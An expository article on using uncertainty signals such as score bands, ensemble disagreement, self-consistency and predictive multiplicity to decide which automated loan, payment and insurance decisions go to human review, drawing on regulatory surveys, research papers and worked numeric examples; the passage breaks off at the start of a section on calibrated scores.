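# Model uncertainty signals as triggers for human review of automated financial decisions

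## How automated financial decisions are made and where human review enters

Banks and insurers use statistical models to decide, or help decide, whether to grant a loan, release a payment or settle a claim. The models are fast and cheap to run, but they make mistakes, more often on some kinds of cases than others. Firms therefore have people review some cases and must choose which ones. One way to choose is to compute an uncertainty signal for each case, a number that should rise when the model's output for that case is less reliable. A review trigger is a rule that sends a case to a person when one or more of these signals cross a set limit.

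Full automation of decisions about customers remains rare. In a 2026 survey of 196 UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 86% used AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Of the 105 firms that answered detailed questions about AI agents (systems that can carry out actions), 22% ran agents that need human approval for certain actions and 2% ran agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to let agents initiate payments or approve customer outcomes within the next year. Reporting on the 2024 survey, the news site The Stack described a middle category of systems that make a range of decisions themselves but need "human oversight for critical or ambiguous decisions". A firm can identify critical decisions by the sum at stake, but it has to measure something other than the sum to identify ambiguous ones.

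### From application to decision

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of £5,000. The lender verifies her identity, stores her application and obtains her credit report. These records typically support a credit decision, according to *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007), a chapter of the credit card lending manual that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank supervisor, wrote for its examiners. A scoring model then turns the data into a single number.

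The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling*, a later chapter of the same manual, explains how a credit score is built. A developer takes a sample of past applications, normally including at least 1,000 that became good accounts, 1,000 that became bad accounts and about 750 that the lender rejected. For ordinary borrowers, a bad account usually means something like a payment 90 days late or a debt written off. The developer looks for characteristics that separate good accounts from bad ones, such as time in the current job or existing debt, and assigns points to each possible value. The rejected applicants have no repayment history, so the developer has to infer how they would have repaid.

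Suppose the applicant's points add up to 640, on a scale where higher means safer. The score by itself only ranks her against other people. To estimate her risk, the lender looks up how often past borrowers with that score defaulted and finds that 6 in 100 did. Her probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that she will fail to repay within a stated period, is therefore 6%. The lender has weighed the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses and set its cutoff, the point at which the decision changes, at a PD of 10%. Her PD is below the cutoff, so the lender approves the loan.

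Newer models have changed the middle of this sequence more than its ends. In 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops with 13 banks that use AI. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that these banks mainly used models built from decision trees for credit scoring, but warns against generalising from so small a sample. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) adds that the banks often automate small retail loans, while in other lending the model supports a human decision. The banks' definitions of a "human in the loop" varied considerably, and at some the human only explained the decision to customers who asked.

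A payment alert follows the same steps, but faster. The model scores a transaction as it happens, and at the ECB's workshop banks, a suspicious score raises an alert that a fraud investigator follows up. The investigator has much less time than a loan underwriter but often has a better way to find the truth, because the bank can ask the customer whether the payment is genuine.

Insurance claims are slower and messier to decide, because the evidence includes documents and photographs and the insurer has to decide how much to pay as well as whether to pay. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group*, on a 2026 meeting of US state insurance regulators, contrasts a system that summarises a claim for a human adjuster with one that routes and pays claims. The second has far more power over the customer. EIOPA (2024), the European Union's insurance authority,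 found that insurers most often use AI with human oversight, which is closer to the first.

Whether a person must make a decision can also depend on its outcome. A model law from the US National Council of Insurance Legislators would require a qualified person to make any decision to deny all or part of a claim, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*. Under such a rule, an insurer could automate only decisions to pay a claim in full, and an uncertainty signal would help it choose which of those to check.

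### Score bands and fixed limits

Lenders were sending doubtful applications to people long before they had modern uncertainty signals. They usually do this by setting a band around the cutoff score. If the cutoff is 620, for instance, a lender might decline everyone below 600, approve everyone at 640 or above, and send the rest to an underwriter. The FDIC manual describes such "cut-off bands" as existing practice in 2007.

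US mortgage insurance has a similar arrangement on a national scale. The Federal Housing Administration insures home loans, and its parent department, HUD, runs almost all of them through its *TOTAL Scorecard*, which returns either "Accept" or "Refer". "Refer" sends the loan to an underwriter, while "Accept" generally exempts it from manual underwriting review. Lenders may not accept or deny a loan on this result alone. Fixed rules can also require human review. In *Mortgagee Letter 2013-05* (2013), HUD told lenders to downgrade an "Accept" to a "Refer" whenever the borrower had a credit score below 620 and debt payments above 43% of income. Some of the ECB's workshop banks also apply more human oversight to larger applications and more complex products.

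Reviewing scores in a band around the cutoff makes sense because a small error there can flip the decision, while the same error far from the cutoff would not. But a fixed band does not account for some scores being less reliable than others. Suppose two applicants both score 700, which is outside the band, but one has twenty years of credit history and the other has three months. Neither application goes to an underwriter, although the second score could easily be off by 100 points. A limit on the amount caps the cost of a mistake but does not reflect how likely the mistake is.

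In an older practice that came closer to measuring reliability, some lenders scored each applicant twice, typically once from the application form and once from credit bureau data, with a separate cutoff for each score. The FDIC manual calls it a "gray area" when an applicant passes one and fails the other, and it advises lenders to track losses for each combination of scores. This is the simplest form of disagreement between models, but because the two scores use different data, a conflict doesn't necessarily mean that either model is wrong.

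### Risk and uncertainty

A high risk and an uncertain risk call for different treatment. With the cutoff still at a PD of 10%, the decision is clear for an applicant whose PD is 30% if thousands of past borrowers with nearly identical files defaulted at about that rate. The lender declines, even though seven in ten such applicants would repay and nobody knows whether this one would. Another applicant might have an unusual file, for which one reasonable model gives a PD of 2% and another gives 30%. The average, 16%, also leads to a decline, but if the 2% is right, the lender has turned away an excellent customer.

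A lender that cared only about expected profit and could learn nothing more should act on the average of the estimates and ignore their spread. The spread becomes useful once someone can find out which estimate is closer to the truth.

Statisticians distinguish between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains in an outcome given the information held on the case. For example, two borrowers with the same steady job and clean record take out the same loan, and one falls ill. The lender could not have predicted which one from their files. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little or unsuitable training data. For example, a lender that has lent almost entirely to salaried employees receives an application from a beekeeper who earns a year's income in three months. The model will still estimate a probability of default, but few past cases support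 the estimate. Data from a few hundred loans to seasonal businesses would reduce this uncertainty.

A signal that combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can prioritize the wrong cases for review. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*). For the applicant with the well-established PD of 30%, the variance is 0.21, all of it aleatoric. For the applicant whose PD is equally likely to be 2% or 30%, the total variance is about 0.134, and only 0.020 of that comes from not knowing the PD. A trigger based on total variance would therefore send the first applicant to an underwriter before the second, even though the second applicant's PD is the uncertain one.

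The line between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the information available. If an underwriter asks for six months of bank statements, some of what had looked like chance becomes predictable. A reviewer can therefore contribute new facts about the applicant, or knowledge of a type of borrower that was rare in the model's training data. A reviewer who has neither and sees only the same file and the same 30% has little to add.

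A reviewer in consumer credit cannot check the model against the right answer either. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which examines how flags for uncertain predictions affect different groups of people, points out that no true outcome exists when the lender decides. The borrower may default later or not at all. A flag therefore gives the reviewer the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, not evidence that the prediction is wrong.

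### Calibration

All of this assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of loans with a PD of 10% default. The FDIC manual gives an example in which a credit bureau's chart indicates that 1 in 20 consumers with a certain score will turn out bad, but the bank finds that 5 in 20 do. The chart implies a PD of 5% for these borrowers, so they would pass a 10% cutoff even though their actual PD at that bank is 25%.

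Calibration is a property of groups, so a perfectly calibrated model can still be unable to distinguish between applicants. This happens if 6% of all applicants default and the model gives every applicant a 6% probability of default. A trigger for human review depends on ranking the cases that the model gets wrong ahead of those it gets right. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis on models that abstain when their confidence is low, breaks down the gap between such models and an ideal one, and shows that calibration alone cannot repair ranking errors.

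### Deciding some cases and passing on the rest

In selective prediction, a system decides some cases and abstains on the others. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) gives the standard formulation. A predictor *f* produces an output for a case *x*, and a selection function *s* returns 1 or 0. The system uses *f*(*x*) when *s*(*x*) = 1 and abstains when *s*(*x*) = 0, in which case a bank sends the case to a person. The best-known version is Chow's rule, which accepts the most probable answer only if its probability is high enough.

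Two quantities describe the result, the automation rate and the error rate among automated cases. The automation rate is the share of cases with *s*(*x*) = 1, and the review rate is the share that remains. (Researchers usually call the automation rate "coverage", which means something else for prediction sets.) Raising the review rate should lower the error rate among automated cases, and the table shows how this might look for 10,000 loan applications. All its figures are invented, and the example assumes that someone could know which decisions were wrong, including refusals of people who would have repaid.

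| Review rate | Sent to a person | Decided automatically | Wrong automated decisions | Error rate among automated cases | Model errors per 100 extra reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10,000 | 600 | 6.0% | – |
| 5% | 500 | 9,500 | 475 | 5.0% | 25 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9,000 | 378 | 4.2% | 19 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 8,000 | 240 | 3.0% | 14 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 6,000 | 120 | 2.0% | 6 |

The last column shows that reviewers find fewer errors per 100 reviews as the lender reviews more applications. The first 500 reviews find 125 of the model's errors, or 25 per 100. By the final step, the rate is 6 per 100, the same as if reviewers picked from all applications at random. If the signal were worthless, every row would show about 6 per 100, and the error rate among automated cases would stay near 6% however many reviewers the lender hired.

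*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends reporting both the share of documents sent to review and the rate of critical errors among those accepted automatically. Neither figure means much without the other. The paper also recommends choosing the limit for automatic acceptance on one set of data and testing it once on another, because a limit tuned and tested on the same cases will look better than it is.

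In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) work out how to allocate a fixed number of reviews under a rule that accepts cases automatically above an upper threshold, rejects them automatically below a lower one and sends those in between to a reviewer. If probabilities are calibrated, the reviewer is always right and both kinds of mistake count equally, then reviewing a case with probability *p* prevents an expected min(*p*, 1 − *p*) errors. That is largest at *p* = 0.5, so the reviews should go to the cases nearest one half. A lender loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan, which is why its cutoff sits at a PD of 10% or so. By the same reasoning, its most valuable reviews are of cases around that cutoff, which is the old score band.

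Muric and Minton also simulated batches of 10,000 cases under 900 pairs of thresholds and three score distributions. Lowering the lower threshold, so that the system automatically rejected fewer borderline cases, increased the number of correct acceptances. Moving the upper threshold had little effect on that number. They attribute this to scores clustering near 1, but it also follows from measuring only correct acceptances. A perfect reviewer accepts the same good cases that the system would have accepted, and the bad cases that a low upper threshold lets through are counted separately.

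The assumption of a perfect reviewer matters a great deal here. Such a reviewer would know how every loan turns out, even when the outcome depends on chance, and so would be as useful on the well-understood 30% applicant as on the beekeeper. Real underwriters cannot foresee an illness, but they can sometimes resolve epistemic uncertainty, which is the main argument for a trigger based on more than the distance from the cutoff.

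### What a trigger needs

A trigger for human review needs a signal that ranks cases by how likely the model is to be wrong, so that mistakes are more common among the flagged cases than among the rest. It also needs a threshold based on the cost of mistakes and reviews and on how many cases staff can review properly.

Human review reduces errors only if reviewers are more accurate than the model on the flagged cases. In the invented table, a review rate of 20% gives reviewers 2,000 applications, 360 of which the model would have got wrong. If they correct 180 of these and introduce no new errors, total errors fall from 600 to 420. If they correct 90 but reverse 120 decisions that were right, total errors rise to 630, even though the error rate among automated cases is still 3%. The FDIC manual similarly warns that a high volume of overrides, human decisions that differ from what the model's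 output would have produced, is equivalent to having no cutoff.

For each case, the firm needs to record the signal, the limit in force at the time, what the reviewer did and how the case turned out. Without this record, nobody can tell whether poor results come from the signal or the reviewer. The record also guards against abuse, since Rabanser shows that someone can manipulate uncertainty signals to hide errors or deny people service while the model's overall accuracy stays high.

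## Disagreement among models

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task. A lender normally averages their outputs to get a single probability of default (PD) for an applicant, and it can use the spread of those outputs as an uncertainty signal. One reasonable model may give an applicant a PD of 2% and another 30%, and the lender can discover this disagreement only by running both.

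Disagreement is an attractive trigger because it is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which a reviewer can sometimes resolve. The lender can also compute it long before anyone knows how the loan turns out. But models trained on the same records can all make the same mistake without disagreeing.

### Building an ensemble

The members have to differ, and the most common way to achieve this is to resample the data. A developer with a file of 20,000 past loans draws 20,000 at random with replacement, so some loans appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. The developer trains a model on this sample and repeats the process, perhaps 100 times. The resampling is called the bootstrap, and combining the resulting models is called bagging. The spread of the models' PDs for an applicant indicates how much the result depends on which past borrowers happened to be in the file.

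Another method keeps the data fixed and changes the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices. In a neural network, the seed determines the starting weights and the order in which the network trains on the records. The seed makes no difference to some simpler models, such as a standard logistic regression, which has a single best solution and reaches it from any seed. An ensemble of these regressions would therefore make identical predictions for everyone, including people the lender knows little about.

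A developer can also train different types of model, such as a logistic regression, a set of decision trees and a neural network. These can disagree on cases with little similar training data, because each type extrapolates differently. The models need to be about equally accurate, or their disagreement may only show that one of them performs poorly.

A lender that already uses a model made of hundreds of decision trees may still have to train more models to measure disagreement. A random forest trains each tree separately on resampled data, so the spread among its trees' predictions is a kind of disagreement. In a boosted model, each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, so the trees' outputs are parts of one score rather than separate estimates. The lender would have to train several complete boosted models and compare their predictions.

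### Measuring disagreement

Suppose an ensemble has *M* members, which give an applicant PDs of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, with a mean of *p̄*. The simplest measure of disagreement is the variance of these scores:

variance = (1/*M*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)²

Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the PD and is easier to interpret.

The vote split uses decisions instead of scores. The lender applies its cutoff to each member's PD and counts the approvals. If *k* of the *M* decisions are approvals, the minority share is the smaller of *k*/*M* and 1 − *k*/*M*, which ranges from zero to one half.

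A more elaborate measure comes from information theory. The entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at *p* = 0.5. The entropy of the ensemble's average PD, or total entropy, splits exactly into two parts:

*H*(*p̄*) = average of the members' *H*(*p*ᵢ) + mutual information

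The average member entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the doubt that would remain even if the lender knew which member to trust. Mutual information estimates epistemic uncertainty by measuring how much, on average, that knowledge would reduce uncertainty about the outcome.

Suppose five models score two applicants. All five give the first applicant a PD of 0.50, while the second receives PDs of 0.05, 0.05, 0.50, 0.95 and 0.95. Both applicants have a mean PD of 0.50 and a total entropy of 1 bit, so a trigger that uses only the mean PD cannot tell them apart. For the first applicant, each model's prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0 and the models agree that default is as likely as not. For the second, a PD of 0.05 or 0.95 has an entropy of about 0.286 bits. The average entropy is therefore (4 × 0.286 + 1)/5, or 0.43 bits, and the mutual information is 0.57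 bits.

Variance splits the same way. The total variance of the outcome is 0.25 for both applicants. For the second, 0.162 of this is the variance of the five PDs and the remaining 0.088 is chance. The two methods often rank cases similarly, but mutual information gives more weight to differences between very low PDs or between very high ones.

### Spread and votes as triggers

A wide spread doesn't necessarily put the decision in doubt. For example, a lender might earn £300 on each repaid loan and lose £2,700 on each default. Approving a loan is then worth £300 − £3,000 × PD on average, which is zero at the lender's cutoff, a PD of 10%. The table shows five invented applicants. Its last column gives the lender's average gain from learning which of an applicant's five PDs is right, assuming each is equally likely to be.

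| Applicant | Five PDs (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Mutual information (bits) | Votes to approve | Gain from knowing the right PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 5 | £0 |
| B | 5, 5, 50, 95, 95 | 40 | 0.57 | 2 of 5 | £60 |
| C | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 14 | 0.06 | 0 of 5 | £0 |
| D | 7, 8, 9, 11, 12 | 2 | 0.003 | 3 of 5 | £18 |
| E | 2, 3, 4, 20, 26 | 10 | 0.07 | 3 of 5 | £126 |

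Applicant C's highest PD is three times the lowest, but all of them are above the cutoff, so the lender should decline whichever one is right. A review would be much more useful for applicant E, whose PDs have a smaller standard deviation. Her average PD is 11%, so the lender would decline, although three of the five models put her well below the cutoff. If one of those three is right, the lender is giving up an average profit of between £180 and £240. A trigger that ranked applicants by standard deviation would send C to an underwriter before E.

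The vote split gets this pair right, but it ignores how far the PDs lie from the cutoff. Applicants D and E both have three votes to approve and two to decline. D's PDs are all within a few points of the cutoff, so the lender has little to gain or lose from the decision, and a reviewer who picked the best of the five estimates would save it only £18. A sensible trigger could first require a split vote and then consider how far the PDs lie on either side of the cutoff.

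The last column does both, but it overstates the reviewer's accuracy, because the reviewer won't always be able to tell which estimate is right. The choice of measure also depends on how the lender uses the probability of default (PD). If the PD determines the interest rate as well as the decision, a wide spread in the estimates matters even when every model would approve the loan.

### When the decision depends on the choice of model

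Two models trained on the same data can be equally accurate and still make different decisions about the same applicant, which is called predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) measures it by comparing the most accurate model that can be found, with an error rate of *R*, with every competing model whose error rate is at most *R* + ε, where ε is a small tolerance such as one percentage point. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competing model would change the decision. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change if the firm replaced its model with a single competitor.

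They illustrate the difference with 100 invented cases in four groups of 25, and four models that are each 75% accurate because each gets a different group wrong. Replacing one model with another changes 50 decisions, the 25 that the old model got wrong and the 25 that the new one gets wrong, so discrepancy is 50%. But every person's decision depends on which model the firm picks, so ambiguity is 100%.

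Discrepancy can be at most 2*R* + ε, where *R* is the current model's error rate and ε is the extra error allowed in its replacement. When two models disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, one of them must be wrong, so they cannot disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. A lender whose model is wrong 6% of the time could therefore change at most 13% of its decisions by switching to a model that is one percentage point worse. Ambiguity can be much higher because it counts everyone whose prediction would change under at least one of many possible switches. In COMPAS, a widely studied US dataset on reoffending, Marx and colleagues found that switching to one model that was 1% less accurate than the best changed the prediction for over 17% of people, while 44% would get a different prediction from at least one model within that margin.

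Models can also make the same decisions but assign very different risks. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) give an example in which two models with almost the same performance make identical yes-or-no predictions, but one puts a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. They compute the lowest and highest risk any competing model gives each person, and count someone as ambiguous if the estimate can move by at least a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 20 percentage points and a 1% tolerance on performance, 35.3% of cases were ambiguous in a breast cancer dataset, 51.4% in a rearrest dataset and 95.8% in a sleep apnea dataset.

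Watson-Daniels and colleagues note that if a firm sent every ambiguous case to a person, its review rate would equal the ambiguity. At 95.8%, the model would be of little use. Ambiguity is measured by searching for a model that performs well but gives a different prediction, and in some datasets a thorough enough search can find one for almost everyone. An ensemble of 20 or 100 ordinary training runs only samples the models that perform well, so it gives a lower, more manageable figure, but Marx and colleagues point out that it can understate how much the choice of model matters.

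### Is a decision that depends on a seed arbitrary?

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 logistic regressions on different subsamples of the COMPAS data and compared their predictions for two people. All 100 agreed about the first person. They split evenly on the second, so a court that picked one of the models at random would have been equally likely to get either prediction for that person.

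Such decisions are objectionable because nobody can justify them to the person affected. A lender can explain why it considers income or existing debts, but it has no reason to prefer one random seed to another. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues, 2024), which is mainly about hiring, adds that people in this position cannot plan, because they may follow the advice they got after a rejection and then find that the next model update has made it worthless. If many firms use the same model, the same accident of training can lead all of them to reject the same person.

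The importance of this disagreement can be overstated. Any cutoff treats people just above and just below it differently, even though they barely differ. A single model, however arbitrary its origin, gives identical files identical answers, which a team of underwriters may not. Human review makes the decision less arbitrary only if the reviewer learns something that the models lacked. Otherwise the outcome depends on which underwriter is on duty instead of which seed the developer chose. Still, a lender that can afford to train 100 models can find out which applicants' outcomes depend on the seed, and it would struggle to justify not checking.

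Cooper and colleagues turn the idea into a signal that they call self-consistency, the probability that two models picked at random from the ensemble make the same decision about a person. If *B*₀ models vote one way and *B*₁ the other, out of *B* in total, then

self-consistency = 1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1))

A three-to-two vote gives an agreement score of 1 − 12/20, or 0.4. In a large ensemble, the score ranges from about 0.5 for an even split to 1 for full agreement. It contains no more information than the vote split, but it is easier to explain to non-specialists.

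### Mortgage and credit data

Cooper and colleagues built a trigger on self-consistency. Their algorithm trains an ensemble on resampled data, returns the majority decision if self-consistency reaches a set minimum, and otherwise abstains. They illustrate it with 101 models and a minimum of 0.75. By the formula above, at least 87 models must agree before the system decides a case.

They applied this to 244,107 New York records from 2017, collected under the US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. They used random forests and repeated the experiment on ten random splits of the data. A single model had an average false negative rate (the share of positive cases it classed as negative) of 10.1% for Hispanic or Latino applicants and 9.4% for everyone else. Among the cases on which the ensemble did not abstain, these rates fell to 3.3% and 2.2%.

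The improvement came with a high abstention rate. To reduce it, the researchers also tried an ensemble whose 101 members were bagged ensembles. It abstained less, and its false negative rates were 8.0% and 5.8%. Averaging within each member had removed much of the disagreement between members, although the applicants were the same. The number of cases that a disagreement trigger flags therefore depends on how stable the members are as well as how uncertain the cases are, and a threshold that works for one ensemble will not carry over to another.

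These mortgage figures are less relevant to credit losses than they seem because the data record what lenders decided, not whether borrowers repaid. An error here means that the model's output differed from a past lender's decision. The comparison is also with single models that have to decide every case, so it doesn't show whether reviewing cases in the old band around the cutoff would have worked as well with the same number of reviews.

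In an older census dataset on incomes, the error rate was close to 40% among the cases where the ensemble abstained and 8% among those it decided, compared with 17% for a single model over all cases. Reviewing 100 abstentions would therefore find about 40 model errors, compared with 17 in 100 cases picked at random. Part of this difference is automatic, because if 100 models split evenly over a person, 50 of them are wrong whatever the true answer is. The drop to 8% among the decided cases is better evidence that disagreement helps identify errors, because models can agree and still be wrong.

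The same researchers used South German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 loans from the 1970s, mainly to study fairness. Individual models had very different error rates for different groups, but after ensembling and abstention, these differences were no longer statistically significant. With so few loans, one model's fairness results can depend heavily on which loans it was trained on. Most lenders have far more data, but they may not for a new product or a small customer segment.

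### How many models are enough

A lender would rather run five models than 100 for each application. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (September 2026), Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate tested how closely a small ensemble can reproduce the review decisions of a large one. For each task, they trained 100 models with different random seeds and similar accuracy. They then repeatedly drew 1, 3, 5, 10 or 30 of these models and compared their results with those of all 100.

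One signal takes the distance between the ensemble's average probability and the cutoff of one half, then subtracts the average change in the members' outputs after small random changes to the input. Cases with a low result go to a person. Neither quantity directly measures disagreement among the members. The ensemble helps mostly by giving a steadier average than one model can.

In a task of judging whether two sentences meant the same thing, about 40% of the wrong predictions were not flagged for review with a single model, compared with about 25% with three models and about 15% with all 100. Adding models beyond about ten made little difference. The larger ensembles also sent more correct predictions to review. Going from one model to five greatly improved how well a small ensemble predicted the disagreement among all 100 models, but going from five to ten improved it only a little.

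For a lender, this suggests starting with five to ten ensemble members. But the four datasets covered film reviews, sentence pairs, incomes and whether a bank's customers would respond to a marketing campaign, and none involved defaults or claims. Banerjee and colleagues also assume that the reviewer is always right. Because the small ensembles came from the same pool of 100, they could only match its conclusions, including any mistakes the whole pool shared.

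### When every member is wrong

If *r* of *K* models are wrong about a yes-or-no outcome, then *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs of models disagree. That number is zero when all the models are right or all are wrong, so a disagreement trigger can catch an error only if at least one model is right.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, June 2026) allows a rough count of the errors this leaves out. Singh and Castillo used data on 17,542 releases from prisons in Catalonia to predict who would return to prison within five years. They found 78 simple points-based scoring systems with similar accuracy and small differences in error rates between groups, then tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019.

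All 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of these people, and two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time, even though the points the models gave to each characteristic varied a great deal. If 78 models are each wrong about 35% of the time, their average agreement could in theory be as low as 54%. Agreement was much higher here because the models tended to be wrong about the same people.

Singh and Castillo also tried a rule that labels a person low-risk if any of the 78 models does, so someone is labeled "will reoffend" only when all 78 agree. All the models were still wrong about 27.8% of the people who did not reoffend, which is about 370 people, or one in five of everyone tested. Full agreement was therefore a poor guarantee of accuracy. At least 28% of the unanimous predictions were wrong, compared with about 35% of all predictions from one of the researchers' ordinary scoring systems,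 which was trained without the search for smaller group differences.

Much of this is chance. Some people with a high risk of reoffending don't reoffend, and no reviewer could have known which ones. But part of it may come from the training data. For releases from 2015 to 2018, the researchers could include only people who had already reoffended, because the five years had not yet passed for the others. As a result, about 55% of the people in the training data had reoffended, compared with 29% in the test data. The training method gave equal weight to both outcomes, which should correct for some of the imbalance. Any remaining distortion would push all 78 models in the same direction, and neither resampling the data nor changing the seed would reveal it.

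Lenders have a similar problem, known as selective labels, because they see repayment only for loans they granted. If a lender has always turned away people with irregular incomes, every model in its ensemble lacks repayment data on them, and the models may happen to extrapolate in the same way. False information can also lead models to agree. When an applicant doubles her income on the form, all the models receive the doubled figure and can agree on a low PD.

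The best remedy is to give the models different information. The lenders in the FDIC's manual did this long ago when they gave each applicant two scores, one from the application form and one from credit bureau data. An inflated income would affect the first score but perhaps not the second. However, each model uses only part of what the lender knows and is probably less accurate as a result, so more of the disagreements will be false alarms.

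Agreement also varies widely between studies. In the COMPAS data, Cooper and colleagues found that about half of all cases had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to an even split. They used random forests, which can fit almost any pattern, trained on resampled data. Singh and Castillo allowed only simple scoring systems in which a worse record could never lower the predicted risk, and suggest that these restrictions may partly explain their higher agreement. A lender with a tightly constrained scorecard should expect fewer split votes, but this agreement is not evidence that the scorecard is right.

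In the Catalan data, disagreement was also concentrated close to the cutoff. If that is typical, a vote-split trigger will mostly select the same cases as a score band, and the extra models will be useful only for the rest, such as applicants B and E in the table, whose average PD is outside a narrow band or gives little indication of how widely the models' estimates vary. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found in simulated data that the most ambiguous cases were unusual ones near the decision boundary, while unusual cases far from it were less ambiguous. This gives some reason to think that disagreement adds information about rare types of borrower, but the result doesn't come from loan data.

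### Agreement in changed conditions

A robotics experiment shows that disagreement among models can fail as a warning signal when conditions change, though it did not test credit models or other financial models. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three models to predict how a block would move when a simulated robot pushed it. In familiar conditions, disagreement was a fair guide to the size of the error one step ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.56. The correlation fell almost to zero as the models predicted further ahead, up to 50 steps, from their own earlier predictions.

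The researchers then made the floor slippery. The error in the predicted position of the block nearly tripled, but disagreement among the models fell by about a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery-floor runs. Changing the lighting, which had no effect on how anything moved, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

Khan and Šiljak traced the failure to the evidence the models used. Every model used the speed of the robot's arm, but none used the block's response to earlier pushes, which was the only sign that the floor had changed. The change therefore did not make their predictions diverge, and Khan and Šiljak argue that a more varied ensemble would not have helped. Comparing each prediction with what happened next did reveal the change, since the prediction error roughly doubled.

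Something similar could happen in lending if, for example, interest rates rose sharply and none of the models used them as an input. Defaults would go up, but the models' predictions would still agree. Comparing the predictions with actual outcomes would eventually expose the problem, but for a loan this takes months rather than a fraction of a second. Lenders therefore need separate checks for unfamiliar cases and conditions.

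### Learning when an ensemble is wrong

All the triggers so far apply a fixed formula to the members' outputs. A second model can instead be trained to recognise outputs that tend to accompany mistakes. *DEGRE*, a paper by Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, does this for medical images. The researchers ran an ensemble of three or five models on images held out of training and recorded whether its answer was right. They then trained a small neural network to predict the mistakes from two numbers, the probability of the ensemble's top answer and a measure the researchers call disagreement. If the predicted chance of a mistake exceeds a limit, the image goes to a doctor.

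Across twelve datasets, the method reduced the area under the curve of error rate against automation rate by an average of 68.2% compared with a standard ensemble (a smaller area is better). On one set of brain scans, with three ensemble members, both methods were about 98% accurate on the images they decided automatically, but the new method sent 5.6% of images to a doctor, compared with 10.2% for the standard ensemble.

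The second number is the entropy of the average prediction, which doesn't measure disagreement. Five PDs of 0.50 have the same average, and so the same entropy, as the set 0.05, 0.05, 0.50, 0.95 and 0.95, and the network would treat the two sets identically. When there are only two possible outcomes, the average probability fully determines the entropy, so the network receives the same information twice. The gains therefore did not come from the spread among the members, and they are not strong support for using the pattern of disagreement.

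Nguyen Hong and colleagues also tested combining confidence and disagreement with a fixed formula instead of a learned one. This did better than confidence alone on one dataset and worse on another. The paper supports the conclusion that learning from past mistakes can improve a trigger, but it doesn't establish how much disagreement contributes.

A lender could try the same approach with the actual variance or vote split as an input. The lender would need past cases with known outcomes, which for loans means waiting for them to be repaid or to default, and it would have outcomes only for the applicants it approved. The second model would also learn from the kinds of mistakes the ensemble made in the past, and according to the paper, the approach can perform worse when the cases change.

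### Ensembles or one larger model

A lender might do better to spend its money on one excellent model than on an ensemble, because a better model would make fewer mistakes and might leave fewer for a reviewer to find. An ensemble does offer information that a single probability of default cannot, since disagreement among its models can help show whether an estimate of 50% is well supported or little more than a guess.

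None of these studies compares an ensemble with one larger model at the same total cost. Banerjee and colleagues compare their ensembles with a single model of the same size, which shows the benefit of adding models but not whether the money would be better spent on one larger model. In the robotics experiment, the three members were trained for about 5% as many steps as a published model, and their errors on one standard measure were more than twice as large. Splitting a fixed budget among many members can therefore make each one noticeably worse.

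A more complex model does not reliably reduce errors either. Singh and Castillo also trained CatBoost, a powerful method that combines many decision trees, on the Catalan data. Its accuracy, averaged over the two outcomes, was 70.7%, compared with 70.0% for their simple scoring systems. When most of the remaining error is due to chance, a bigger model or ensemble will not remove it.

The computing needed to train many models is mainly a problem for large ones. Ganesh and colleagues consider it impractical to train enough versions of the systems that assess video interviews, and they note that even a lender with unlimited computing power would usually have only one dataset to train on. Training on ordinary credit data takes far less computing. Cooper and colleagues trained several million small models in about ten hours of computing time. A lender with models of this kind can build both an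 ensemble and the best single model it can, then use past loans with known outcomes to count how many errors each would have found per 100 reviews.

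## Calibrated scores and prediction sets

A lender with a single model can use the distance between an applicant's probability of default (PD) and the cutoff as its uncertainty signal. If its underwriters review the cases closest to the cutoff first and continue until they run out of time, the reviewed cases form a band of scores around the cutoff whose width depends on staffing.

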